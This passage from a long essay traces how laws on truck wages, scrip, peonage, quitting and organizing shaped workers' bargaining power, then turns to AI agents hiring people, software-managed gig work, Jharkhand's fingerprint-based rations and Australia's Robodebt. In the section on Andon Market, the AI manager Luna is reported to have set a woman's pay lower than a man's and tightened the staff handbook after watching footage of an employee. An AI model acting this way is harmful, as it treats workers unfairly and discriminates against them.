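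The Wages Act 1986 replaced the Truck Acts with a rule for all employees. An employer could make a deduction only if a statute, the contract or a written agreement allowed it, and deductions for missing stock or cash could not exceed 10 percent of wages. Workers could complain to an industrial tribunal. The MP Clare Short warned that the change would make fines for lateness and absence more likely (Hansard). Her concern was reasonable, since the rule relied largely on the contract, and someone who badly needs a job may sign one that allows heavy fines. But the rule protected office workers for the first time, and a tribunal was easier for a worker to use than a criminal court.

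### Scrip laws in American courts

American states passed similar laws, but courts struck some of them down. In *Godcharles v. Wigeman* (1886), Pennsylvania's highest court threw out a law requiring certain employers to pay in money, calling it "an insulting attempt to put the laborer under a legislative tutelage." In *State v. Goodwill* (1889), West Virginia's highest court struck down a ban on scrip that employers would not redeem in money. The judges objected that the law applied only to certain industries and interfered with freedom of contract.

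British opponents had made much the same argument. In 1831, the MP Joseph Hume called the principle of the Truck bill mistaken (Hansard). Another opponent of early wage legislation said that Parliament underrated British workmen if it thought they could not look after themselves (Hansard). The argument is strongest for a worker who can easily change jobs and much weaker for a miner who must accept scrip or leave his house.

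In *Knoxville Iron Co. v. Harbison* (1901), the United States Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that let workers keep accepting scrip but required the employer to redeem it in cash on demand, including for anyone who had bought it in good faith. Harbison was a dealer who had bought orders for coal from the company's workers. Letting buyers redeem scrip partly solved the problem that had defeated the Scottish miners, because a dealer could sue without risking a job or a home. A buyer who could redeem scrip at full value should also have paid workers more for it.

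The law let employers wait until payday, or for 30 days after issuing scrip, before redeeming it. A worker who needed food before then still had to spend the scrip at the company store or sell it at a discount, so the right to cash on payday did little for workers who had already spent most of their wages.

### Counting room and board as wages

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set the federal minimum wage, did not ban payment in kind. It lets employers count board, lodging and similar benefits toward the minimum at their "reasonable cost", which excludes any profit. Anker and Anker (2017), in *In Kind Benefits as Partial Payment of Wages*, set out how the government calculates it for housing:

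reasonable cost = operation and maintenance + depreciation + interest of up to 5.5 percent on the depreciated investment

If that comes to more than the fair rent, the employer can count only the fair rent.

Suppose an employer houses a worker in a cabin with a depreciated value of $40,000. Each year the employer spends $1,400 on upkeep, loses $1,600 to depreciation and counts $2,200 in interest. The total is $5,200, or $100 a week. Her meals cost another $50 a week. At $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum when Anker and Anker wrote, her wages for 40 hours' work must total at least $290.

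| Rule | Counts toward the minimum | Least the employer must pay in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cost | $150 | $140 |
| Reasonable cost, but similar cabins rent for $70 a week | $120 | $170 |
| Reasonable cost, with pay in kind limited to 30 percent of the minimum | $87 | $203 |

The limit in the last row is typical of countries that set one, but federal law has no such limit. An employer whose housing is expensive can therefore pay very little cash without making a profit on the rent. The fair-rent rule helps only if there are other landlords' rents to compare. In a company town, the employer's own costs may be the only check on the rent.

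Federal rules also require the worker to accept the benefits voluntarily, but courts have generally treated taking the job as acceptance. Some states are stricter. California, Maryland, New York and Texas require written consent, and several states set the amounts that employers can count toward wages. In 2017, California allowed $42.33 a week for a private room and Connecticut only $4. Connecticut had clearly not updated its figure for years, but this helped employees, because employers there could subtract less from their cash pay.

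### International rules and national limits

The International Labour Organization, a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions agree on labor standards, adopted the *C95 Protection of Wages Convention, 1949* (1949). It allows payment in kind for only part of a wage, and only where this is customary or desirable in the industry. The goods must suit the worker's family, be fairly valued, and not include strong liquor. The convention also bars employers from restricting how workers spend their wages or forcing them to use a company store. Where workers have no access to other stores, governments must try to ensure either that prices are fair or that the store does not operate for profit.

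In 1951, the workers' representatives at the ILO tried and failed to ban paying farm workers' minimum wages in kind. Twenty years later, delegates considered asking governments to cap the percentage paid in kind where possible, but a committee removed the proposal by a narrow majority. Each government that ratifies the convention is responsible for enforcing it.

Anker and Anker surveyed 162 countries and found that national laws vary widely. Only about 10 percent barred employers from counting benefits in kind as wages. The survey identified 44 countries that capped the share of wages paid in kind, and the median cap was 30 percent. Brazil allowed up to 70 percent of the minimum wage, while Cambodia allowed nothing for workers at or below the minimum and more as pay rose. At least 41 percent of countries required workers or their union to agree in some form to payment in kind, but only about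 half of these required a written or collective agreement. In Haiti, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, an employer who ran the only store within workers' reach had to charge fair prices or sell without profit.

A legal limit on payment in goods can fail if the employer decides what the goods are worth. An employer could count $50 of food as $80 of wages and still comply with an $80 limit. Some countries address this by valuing goods at market prices, the employer's cost or amounts fixed in law, but 15 countries in the survey relied on a general standard such as "fair and reasonable," which makes it hard for a low-paid worker to contest the employer's valuation.

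Employers can still provide benefits when the law does not count them as wages. Vietnam did not let employers subtract benefits from pay, yet a 2013 survey of 68 firms there found that 62 percent of employees received lunch, which came on top of their legally protected wages.

Mexico's constitution has one of the clearest bans on paying wages in anything but money. Article 123 requires employers to pay in legal tender, not goods, vouchers or tokens, and voids any contract that makes workers shop at a particular store. In 2008, Mexico's Supreme Court applied this to Walmart's Mexican subsidiary, which had paid a worker partly in vouchers for its own stores. The ruling helped employees in towns with other shops, since they could immediately spend that part of their wages elsewhere.

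### Did the bans take away useful credit?

Tan argues that British workers benefited from truck because other credit usually cost at least as much, and concludes that the evidence does not support banning similar practices today. Tan adds that company stores protected employers from independent shops with local power over prices. If a village's only independent shop raised its prices, workers would be worse off and the employer might have to raise wages to keep them. Closing the company store could therefore leave workers with a different monopoly.

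The Scottish evidence supports part of this. Ralph Moore, a government inspector of mines, thought the stores were often cheaper than small local traders, and said many men could not wait even a week for their wages. A ban on store credit could push such men toward pawnbrokers. The 1887 ban on interest could also have made employers less willing to give advances.

But employers were partly responsible for the need to borrow. The storekeeper at Carnbroe admitted asking staff to get men to take advances more often. Poundage was also expensive, since 5 percent on money paid one week early amounts to 260 percent a year in simple interest. Moore's remedy was to let workers draw at least two thirds of their wages every Monday and Friday.

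Eastern Scotland offers some support for this. Employers there paid weekly or fortnightly, poundage was rare, and stores had been disappearing since about 1831. Food cost about the same as in the west, and the inquiry thought the eastern miners were perhaps better off. More frequent pay was probably not the only reason for the difference, since two weeks between paydays was long enough to keep truck going in the west.

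### Where cash made a difference

Cash was most useful in a place like Prescot, where independent shops sold the same food for less. If Chesworth had received all 35 shillings in coin, he could have bought the same food and kept 8 to 11 shillings instead of one, as long as his employer did not cut his rate. Such a cut would have been harder to make because employers in the town who already paid cash were competing for the same workers.

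A miner paid in cash but with nowhere else to shop would have spent it at the company store, at the same prices. A few independent shops might not have helped much, since Moore observed that company stores generally set the prices for the shops around them. Cars and unions later helped create competitors to the company stores in West Virginia's company towns, which a law on how wages were paid could not do.

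Even in an isolated town, a worker paid in cash could save for a strike or a move, unlike the Russian workers paid in goods. But he could save only what was left after rent and food, and the Truck Acts did not limit rent.

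## Did laws protecting the right to quit and to organize work better?

Savings help a worker leave only if the law lets him quit and lets someone else hire him. After the Civil War, southern legislators passed laws punishing workers who quit while in debt and employers who hired away each other's workers. Bernstein (1996), in *The Law and Economics of Post-Civil War*, adds that emigrant agent laws essentially banned recruiters from signing up southern workers for jobs in other states.

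### Fines for hiring another planter's workers

Offering a job to someone already under contract was called enticement. In Arkansas, a planter who did this faced a fine of $25 to $500 and had to repay any advances the first employer had made to the worker. In 1923, one plantation company there paid a sharecropper's previous employers for the right to hire him, but the courts still found it guilty. In North Carolina, John Bridges agreed in 1911 to work for A. M. Harris and later quit after a dispute over wages. Harris pursued him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

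In *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, Naidu (2010) measured how these fines affected workers. Most southern labor laws are hard to study because sheriffs enforced them against Black workers as they pleased. But planters brought enticement cases against each other and could afford to pay, so the size of the fine should have affected whom they hired. Naidu used the work histories of 172 Black farmers in Jefferson County, Arkansas, some going back to 1890. Sharecroppers usually signed year-long contracts, which brought them under the law, while day laborers seldom did. The study therefore tested whether sharecroppers in particular moved less when the maximum fine was higher.

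In an average year, 17 percent moved. Doubling the fine from its average of $126 would have cut that share to 12 percent. Raising the fine by 10 percent would have cut the share by about half a percentage point, or 3 percent of the average. The abstract of Naidu's published article reports a 12 percent fall for the same 10 percent increase, but the detailed estimates in the January 2010 draft do not support an effect that large. Those estimates also come from a single county, where the fine changed only twice.

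Naidu's wage data cover 11 southern states up to 1930. A 10 percent higher fine lowered daily farm wages by between 0.11 and 0.17 percent, so doubling the fine would have lowered them by about 1 percent. These figures probably understate the harm, because they measure day laborers' wages and the law mainly bound sharecroppers. Legislators may also have raised fines when wages were already changing for other reasons. The result remained when Naidu allowed for separate trends in each state and for the price of cotton, but neither check can rule out that possibility.

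### Quitting as fraud

Congress had tried to end forced labor for debt soon after the Civil War. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 banned involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The Anti-Peonage Act of 1867 voided any state law that made people work off a debt, and made holding someone in that condition punishable by one to five years in prison or a fine of at least $1,000.

Alabama got around these rules by treating workers who quit as swindlers. Its law punished anyone who took an advance on wages under a written contract while intending to cheat the employer. At first prosecutors had difficulty proving that intent, as the law required. In 1903 the legislature let them prove it by showing only that the worker had left without just cause and had not repaid the money. A jury could convict on that evidence unless the defendant rebutted it, and Alabama's courts did not let defendants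 testify about intentions they had never told anyone.

In December 1907 Alonzo Bailey took a $15 advance from the Riverside Company and agreed to work on its farm for a year at $12 a month. The company was to keep $1.25 a month from his pay until he had repaid the advance. He left in early February. A jury convicted him, and the judge imposed a fine of $30 and costs, with 136 days of hard labor if he could not pay. At his contract wage, 136 days' work was worth about $54.

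In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The majority reasoned that the state could not have authorized the company to seize Bailey and make him work, so it could not make him work by threatening him with prison either. Although Bailey had agreed to the contract and his employer could sue him for breaking it, the state could not force him to carry it out.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that workers would get worse terms if employers could do nothing when workers broke their word. He thought a state could "throw its weight on the side of performance" if the contract was fair. Research on industrial Britain gives this argument some support. Naidu and Yuchtman found that criminal penalties for breaking labor contracts let workers commit to jobs with lower but steadier wages. But a worker can judge whether a contract is fair only by comparing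 it with other offers, and the laws against enticement and outside recruiters reduced the number of offers southern workers received.

### How long debt bondage lasted

The Bailey decision did not end these laws elsewhere. Georgia's highest court upheld a similar law because defendants there could make an unsworn statement to the jury. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that distinction in *Taylor v. Georgia* (1942). Florida's legislature dropped its rule about evidence of intent in 1913, restored it in 1919, and reenacted it in 1941 and 1943.

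In January 1943 Florida police arrested a laborer named Pollock, who could not read, for taking a $5 advance and failing to work it off. He had no lawyer and believed that owing money to an employer he had left made him guilty. He pleaded guilty and got a $100 fine, or 60 days in jail if he could not pay. To appeal, he had to post a bond of $500.

In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), Florida argued that its rule about intent had played no part in the conviction because Pollock had admitted the crime. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that Florida's lawmakers knew the rule could not survive a contested trial. The Court saw no purpose in keeping the rule except to frighten defendants out of contesting the charge, and it struck down the whole law.

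The court also explained why quitting deserves this protection. A worker's general defense against low pay, long hours or bad treatment is "the right to change employers." Without it, workers have no power to improve their conditions and employers have no incentive to do so. Other workers are harmed too, because they have to compete with people who cannot leave. In *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor*, Pope (2010) bases a test for other labor rights on this passage, which he calls the Pollock principle.

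Such laws also worked without a trial, and not only in the South. A federal commission reported that the most complete system of peonage in the country had probably existed in Maine's lumber camps. Recruiters in Boston told men that the camps were near towns, but some had to walk 60 or 70 miles into the forest. A 1907 Maine law made it a crime to leave, with intent to defraud, before working off advances, but local justices generally ignored intent. When constables caught a man who had left, the employer could pay his fine and take him back to the camp to work off the fine as well as the advances.

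The federal ban on peonage was hard to enforce. An investigator estimated in 1907 that a third of large planters were holding Black workers in peonage, according to American Heritage. Daniel's *The Shadow of Slavery* describes cases in which witnesses disappeared and juries acquitted employers. Federal prosecutors had also turned down many cases because they could find no debt. In *Circular No. 3591* (1941), Attorney General Biddle told them to charge employers with involuntary servitude instead, which did not require a debt. By then peonage cases were a substantial part of the work of the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers, according to Goluboff's *Lost Origins of Civil Rights* (2001). In the early 1970s, more than a century after the Anti-Peonage Act, the department was still receiving about fifty complaints a year and investigating few of them, according to Daniel.

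### Letting migrants change employers

None of these cases shows how much the right to change employers raises pay. The best estimate comes from the United Arab Emirates, where migrants make up 96 percent of the private workforce. Employers there usually provide lodging, often in large camps, and pay for health insurance. Until 2011, migrants also needed a No-Objection Certificate from their employer to move to another firm, even when their contract ended. Some employers reportedly charged workers substantial fees for the certificate. A worker who got neither a contract renewal nor a certificate had to leave the country for at least six months.

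From January 2011, workers whose contracts had ended no longer needed the certificate. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016) measured employers' power by comparing what happened when contracts ended before and after this change, using government contract records matched with monthly payroll data from thousands of firms. Standard contracts lasted three years, so workers and firms had settled most expiry dates long before the government announced the reform.

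In a draft of the study, *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market* (2015), real earnings rose by more than 10 percent after a contract ended under the new rule. The Economist's *Wages of chagrin* (2016) reports that the rise happened within three months. The monthly rate of changing employers at the end of a contract more than doubled but stayed below 1 percent. The bigger change was in the monthly probability of leaving the country at that point, which fell by about 4 percentage points, so firms kept more of their workers after losing the power to block them from moving.

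Both pay and retention rose after the reform. Economists would expect this if firms had been holding pay down and losing workers who preferred to go home, whereas an ordinary increase in labor costs would have led firms to employ fewer of these workers. Workers also gained without leaving, because an employer has reason to pay more when it knows that a rival can hire its staff. The reform did not change who owned the camps, but a worker who changed jobs could expect the new employer to provide a bed.

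The draft estimates that firms had been paying these migrants about 56 percent of what an extra worker added to revenue, and that the reform raised this to as much as 73 percent. In the simple model of monopsony, that means the elasticity of labor supply to a firm rose from about 1.3 to 2.7. The 73 percent figure may be too high. If an extra worker had still added the same revenue, a rise from 56 to 73 percent would have increased pay by 30 percent, but the study measured an increase of about 10 percent.

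People who had not yet arrived did worse. Firms with many expiring contracts hired fewer newcomers after the reform and offered them lower starting pay, although the drop in hiring is less certain than the drop in pay. These losses lend some support to Holmes's argument that workers can get worse terms when employers cannot hold them to a job. The economist Glen Weyl has defended the Gulf states' restrictions on similar grounds, because migrants earn much more there than at home. The payroll records do not cover people firms never hired, so Naidu and colleagues could not measure what those people lost. The reform also left workers tied to their employers until their contracts ended.

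### Organizing on the employer's land

American law had also kept miners from organizing. Many coal companies made new employees sign a promise not to join a union. Unions called these promises yellow-dog contracts. In *Hitchman Coal & Coke Co. v. Mitchell* (1917), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the United Mine Workers from recruiting men at a West Virginia mine who had made such a promise. Ten years later a federal appeals court upheld similar orders protecting more than 300 coal companies in the state. An organizer who ignored such an order could go to jail for contempt of court.

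The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 made yellow-dog contracts, in which workers promised not to join a union, unenforceable in federal court. It also barred federal judges from issuing orders against peaceful strikes, meetings, publicity and payments to strikers. A union could therefore hand out food and tents without risking a federal court order to stop. But companies could still fire union members, evict them and keep organizers off their land.

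The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 limited some of those powers. It banned employers from running their own unions or firing workers for union activity, and required them to bargain with a union that a majority of workers had chosen. A new federal board could order an employer to rehire a worker and pay lost wages. One of its first cases came from Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, a town that the steelmaker Jones & Laughlin had built. The board ordered the company to rehire ten men, who had been out of their jobs for more than a year by the time the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1937. The Act excluded farm workers and domestic servants, so it did not protect sharecroppers or field hands, whose employers often housed them.

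A right to organize is hard to use in a town where the employer owns every place to meet. *Republic Aviation Corp. v. NLRB* (1945) helped by letting employees discuss unions on company property during their own time. In North Belmont, North Carolina, a company-owned mill village, the mills let other groups use a meeting hall but refused it to a textile union. In *NLRB v. Stowe Spinning Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court agreed with the National Labor Relations Board that this was unlawful discrimination, but told it to order only equal treatment. Under such an order, a company might have been able to keep the union out by closing its hall to everyone.

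The Constitution gave residents a separate protection. Chickasaw, Alabama, looked like any other suburb of Mobile, but the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned its houses, streets and shops. When Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature near the post office, the company told her to stop. She refused, and a deputy arrested her for trespass. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction, five to three. The majority reasoned that the company had opened the town to the public, and that the town's residents needed free access to information as much as anyone else. The state therefore could not punish Marsh for handing out literature there just because a company owned the sidewalk.

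The same reasoning would protect someone handing out union leaflets. But it would not stop the company from firing a worker who took one, so residents still needed the 1935 Act.

The Court extended the *Marsh* rule to a shopping center in 1968, allowing a union to picket a supermarket there, but soon changed course. In *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972), it let a mall in Portland, Oregon, ban antiwar leaflets. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), it held that striking warehouse workers had no constitutional right to picket their employer's store inside a mall. *Marsh* still covers private property that works like a whole town. An employer that owned the homes and the only shop, but left the streets and policing to the county, might fall outside it.

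Outside organizers also have limited rights under the 1935 Act. Since *NLRB v. Babcock & Wilcox Co.* (1956), an employer has usually been able to keep them off its land if they have another reasonable way to reach its workers. The Court tightened this rule in *Lechmere, Inc. v. NLRB* (1992) but kept an exception for isolated workers who live where they work, such as those in mining and logging camps. The exception is therefore more likely to apply to the old coal towns than to an ordinary factory.

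California went further for farm workers, letting union organizers visit farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that this took the growers' property and therefore required compensation. None of the nursery's workers lived on its land, so the case did not settle what happens when an employer is also the landlord. In *State v. Shack* (1971), a New Jersey farmer had tried to keep a lawyer and a health worker from visiting migrant workers who lived on his farm. The state's highest court held that owning the land did not give him the right to cut those workers off from help.

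### Compared with laws on how wages are paid

The evidence that workers gain is stronger for freedom to change employers than for the Truck Acts and scrip laws. No study of those laws isolates their effect as well as the comparison in the Emirates, where earnings rose by more than 10 percent. Union miners earned 30 to 40 percent more than nonunion miners in some periods, but that gap does not isolate the effect of the 1932 and 1935 Acts.

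| Law | Best evidence on pay | Who enforced it | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages in money | Prices at nearby shops | Workers and dealers who sued; later inspectors | Other shops |
| Ban on debt bondage | None that isolates the ban | Federal prosecutors; workers who appealed | Other employers |
| Freedom to change employers (Emirates) | Earnings up more than 10 percent | Officials who issued work permits | Other employers |
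| Right to organize | Union pay gap, partly due to other causes | Federal labor board and courts | An employer that needs its workers |

The reform in the Emirates was probably also the easiest to enforce. Employers had relied on the government to refuse a new permit to anyone without a certificate, and the government stopped doing so. No inspector had to visit a workplace, and no worker had to testify against the company that housed him. The Norris-LaGuardia Act similarly required federal judges only to stop issuing orders. The 1935 Act was harder to enforce because the board had to investigate why each worker had lost his job.

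A law that only stops officials from helping employers still works only if those officials obey it. The Bailey decision should have been easy to enforce, since states only had to stop prosecuting people who quit. But Florida kept its law allowing such prosecutions for another 33 years, and Pollock could challenge it only because outsiders helped him appeal.

The right to change employers does little for a worker if nobody else is hiring. With no machine to replace her, the technician earned 60, or 70 if another plant offered her that much. Abolishing a rule against accepting such offers would raise her pay by 10, but only if the other plant exists. Wage-payment laws could help a worker with only one possible employer, as long as she had a choice of shops. Organizing required neither a second employer nor a second shop, but it was effective only if the employer lost something when its workers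 stopped working.

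## Do automated systems already hire people and control access to necessities?

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, hire few people. Ordinary software assigns and checks the work of far more people. Governments also use software to help decide whether millions of people get food, income or medical care.

### Tasks posted by AI agents

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on February 1, 2026. An agent searches the site's list of people by location and hourly rate, then either messages one of them or posts a task, called a bounty. The site holds the money until the worker sends proof, usually a photo. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some of the first offers: $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place, $5 for photos of things an AI would find "fascinating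 or confusing," and a request to collect a package from a post office.

Far more people have signed up with RentAHuman than have found work there. According to Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the site had more than 590,000 registered workers by March, and Tani said they had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That is less than one job for every hundred workers. A Wired journalist who cut his rate to $5 an hour still heard nothing. The site's undated home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no number of completed jobs.

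The number of tasks on offer is also easy to overstate. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public listing on February 20 and found 303, while the home page advertised 12,049 bounties. One listing can ask hundreds of people to do the same thing on social media, and the 303 listings had room for exactly 12,049 workers. The home page was probably counting places for workers, not listings, and the 11,300 active bounties that Becher reports for March may be places too. The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications, and only 37 had the status "completed."

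It is also unclear how many of the employers are AI agents. About a third of the February listings came through the software channels built for agents, but people can use those channels too, and agents can post through an ordinary web browser. In October Liteplo said that people who run or use agents post most of the tasks, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). One recent task paid $70 for holding a sign in a Budapest square for two hours. The sign said that an AI had hired the person holding it, but a Hungarian artist had posted the task.

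*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), an audit at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the fullest picture of what these jobs involve. It covers 981 listings collected on May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Two rival sites had almost no listings. Of the 981, 779 described a task for a worker, and more than half of those were already marked "cancelled." Two people independently coded what each listing required, and a third settled their disagreements.

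Many listings requested a lot of proof. About 31 percent requested something that identified the worker, 27 percent requested video, and 24 percent requested the use of the worker's own account on another service. Nearly a fifth requested work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. The posted price covers all of this, so a worker gets nothing extra for giving her name and showing her face for a small errand. The audit covered only what listings requested, not what workers sent or whether anyone paid them.

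Some listings carried a label naming the requester as an agent or bot, and YeckehZaare compared these with listings labeled human:

| Requirement | All 779 listings | Agent or bot label (72) | Human label (676) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |
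| Financial proof, such as a receipt | 10.3% | 13.9% | 9.5% |

At least one of three requirements (physical action, proof of location or repeated checks) appeared in 75.0 percent of the agent-labeled listings and 55.3 percent of the human-labeled ones. The data do not support the conclusion that AI employers watch people more closely. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the results and calls it a hypothesis. The 72 agent-labeled listings came from only 20 requester names, and nobody verified the labels. Without the listings under one of those names, repeated checks were less common in the agent-labeled listings than in the human-labeled ones.

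The kind of work explains much of the gap. Thirty of the 72 agent-labeled listings were for research fieldwork, and all 30 met the test. Of the other 42 listings, 57 percent (24) met it, close to the figure for human requesters. The safer reading is that agents, or people using that label, mostly wanted someone to go to a place and do a task there.

### A shop with an AI manager

RentAHuman's workers do single errands, but at Andon Market, a gift shop and bookshop in San Francisco, an AI agent manages regular staff. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened the shop in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the startup gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card and told it to make a profit, which Luna had not done by August. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening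 hours, and hired the staff. It had hired three people by the time it first fired someone, according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*.

One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but had lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning and, after further prompting, dismissal, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

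Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) calls the shop a stunt, though possibly also a sign of things to come, and suspects that the humans led Luna to fire the worker. After the firing, Luna moved quickly to fill the job and recommended an applicant who had missed the first interview.

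The staff also had protection that Luna could not take away, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. According to Fortune (2026), the company wrote when it opened the shop, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." A worker whose legal employer was an AI-run producer might have nobody above the manager to appeal to.

Luna made two other decisions that went against its workers, with no record of such prompting. According to SUCCESS, it updated the staff handbook after reviewing security footage that showed an employee checking a phone during a slow hour. It also set women's pay $2 an hour lower than a man's it had hired.

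### Managers made of software

Ordinary software has managed people for longer than agents like Luna, and on a much larger scale. Fairwork, an Oxford University project that rates working conditions on job platforms, found in its US report (Fairwork, 2025) that a nurse who takes shifts through an app may deal with software at every step. The software approves her for the shift, notifies the hospital, clocks her in and out, and sends her pay. Apps for elder-care workers track the workers' location and alert them if they are too far away to reach the next client on time. Drivers and couriers use a chatbot to dispute their pay, cancel shifts and ask for help in emergencies.

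These workers work for companies owned by people, but they can seldom reach a person. This limits their ability to complain more than their ability to leave. A driver can often sign up with another app, but it is hard to resolve a complaint when only a chatbot responds.

The World Bank estimates that up to 435 million people find work through online platforms, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing*, though software does not necessarily manage all of them closely. A separate Fairwork report (2025) examined 16 such platforms, and only four could show that workers consistently earn the local minimum wage after costs. Some of the other 12 may also meet that standard but have lacked the records to prove it. Fairwork credited seven platforms with systems to ensure that workers get paid on time for all the work they complete.

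Some of these people prepare the data that AI systems learn from. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten such workers in China and Australia. Most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and usually earned A$6 a day or less. They often could not tell whether a person or an AI had judged their work and had few ways to contest a bad judgment. All ten said they were getting less work as AI improved and that the remaining tasks were harder.

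Yang also describes how companies respond when experienced workers leave because of the pay. Training replacements costs money, so some companies have turned to people who have fewer alternatives and are less likely to quit, for example by hiring disabled workers through local government programs. The theory of monopsony predicts this, though ten interviews cannot show how common it is.

### Paid in gift cards

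Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, still pays some people in store credit. According to its current *FAQs*, workers in the United States can choose between a bank transfer and an Amazon gift card. Workers abroad can only take a gift card, unless Amazon considers them eligible for transfers to an American bank account. The service stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, so this practice is more likely to shrink than to grow.

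For a worker abroad who cannot be paid into a bank account, the Amazon gift card is somewhat like scrip in a mining town. She cannot pay rent with it or save it toward moving unless she finds someone to buy it. But Amazon is not her landlord or her only grocer, and it charges her the same prices as anyone else. The customers who post the tasks set the pay, so Amazon could not quietly take back a raise the way West Virginia's company stores reportedly did.

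Workers who fail an automated identity check, which usually takes a few minutes, cannot use the marketplace, and under its terms "the decision is final." New workers also wait at least ten days before they can withdraw any money, and customers have up to 30 days to approve or reject each piece of work.

### What machines still leave to people

RentAHuman's listings suggest that people still have an advantage in going places and handling objects, but that advantage is shrinking. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

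Robots with a 96 percent success rate still need human help, but not from many people. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 parts in an eight-hour shift and a person spends two minutes dealing with each failure. Forty failures take 80 minutes, so one person can look after six robots. If the success rate rises to 99 percent, one person can look after 24. The plant then needs a quarter as many people for this work, though the robots still cannot run without them.

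Robots do worse without a system built for the job. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose AI models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation also leaves out some of what makes physical work hard, such as dirt, wear and people who get in the way. The technician who clears blocked pipes would probably be harder to replace than someone who packs parts on a fixed line.

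Work done on a computer is changing faster. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 percent, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). People still did better on most of the projects, but freelancers have already lost a large part of the advantage they had in 2025.

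### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Company towns also had power over people because they controlled what people lived on. The best evidence on what happens when a machine controls access to food comes from Jharkhand, a state in eastern India where poor households buy heavily subsidized grain from licensed local shops. Some shopkeepers sold part of the grain elsewhere and recorded sales that never happened. To stop them, the state installed devices in the shops that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national identity database.

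Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, worked with the state to randomly choose which areas got the devices first, in an experiment covering 15 million recipients. The fingerprint check by itself did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. A fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain she took home. The average household's cost of collecting food rose slightly, and households that had not already registered an identity number with the program received 10 percent less.

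In 2017 the state also began using the devices' records to set grain deliveries. If the records showed that a shopkeeper should still have unsold grain, the state sent that much less the next month. Theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that households received, presumably because some shopkeepers had already sold the missing grain and so had less to hand out.

For every 100 rupees' worth of food that the state stopped sending, households entitled to it lost roughly 20 to 35 rupees' worth, and the rest had already been going missing. This second result is less certain than the first because the new rule took effect in both groups of areas, so the estimate relies on comparing periods before and after the rule.

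### Robodebt in Australia

In Jharkhand, a shopkeeper could see the customer when a device failed, but people affected by Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, might not know anything was wrong until they got a letter. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. People on benefits had to report their income every two weeks, and software compared these reports with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 two-week periods and calculated a debt.

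That method gives wrong results for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software divides her yearly income of A$26,000 by 26 and records earnings of A$1,000 for each fortnight she was on benefits. It then issues a demand for her to repay money she was entitled to.

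To defend herself, she had to find payslips that could be several years old. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2021), the Federal Court said the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and later agreed to return the money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal."

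Officials chose the method and kept using it after people challenged it, so the software alone is not to blame. The software let them apply one bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people without anyone reviewing each case. It also shifted the work of checking from the government to people who had much less time and money to do it.

### Medicaid and 80 hours a month

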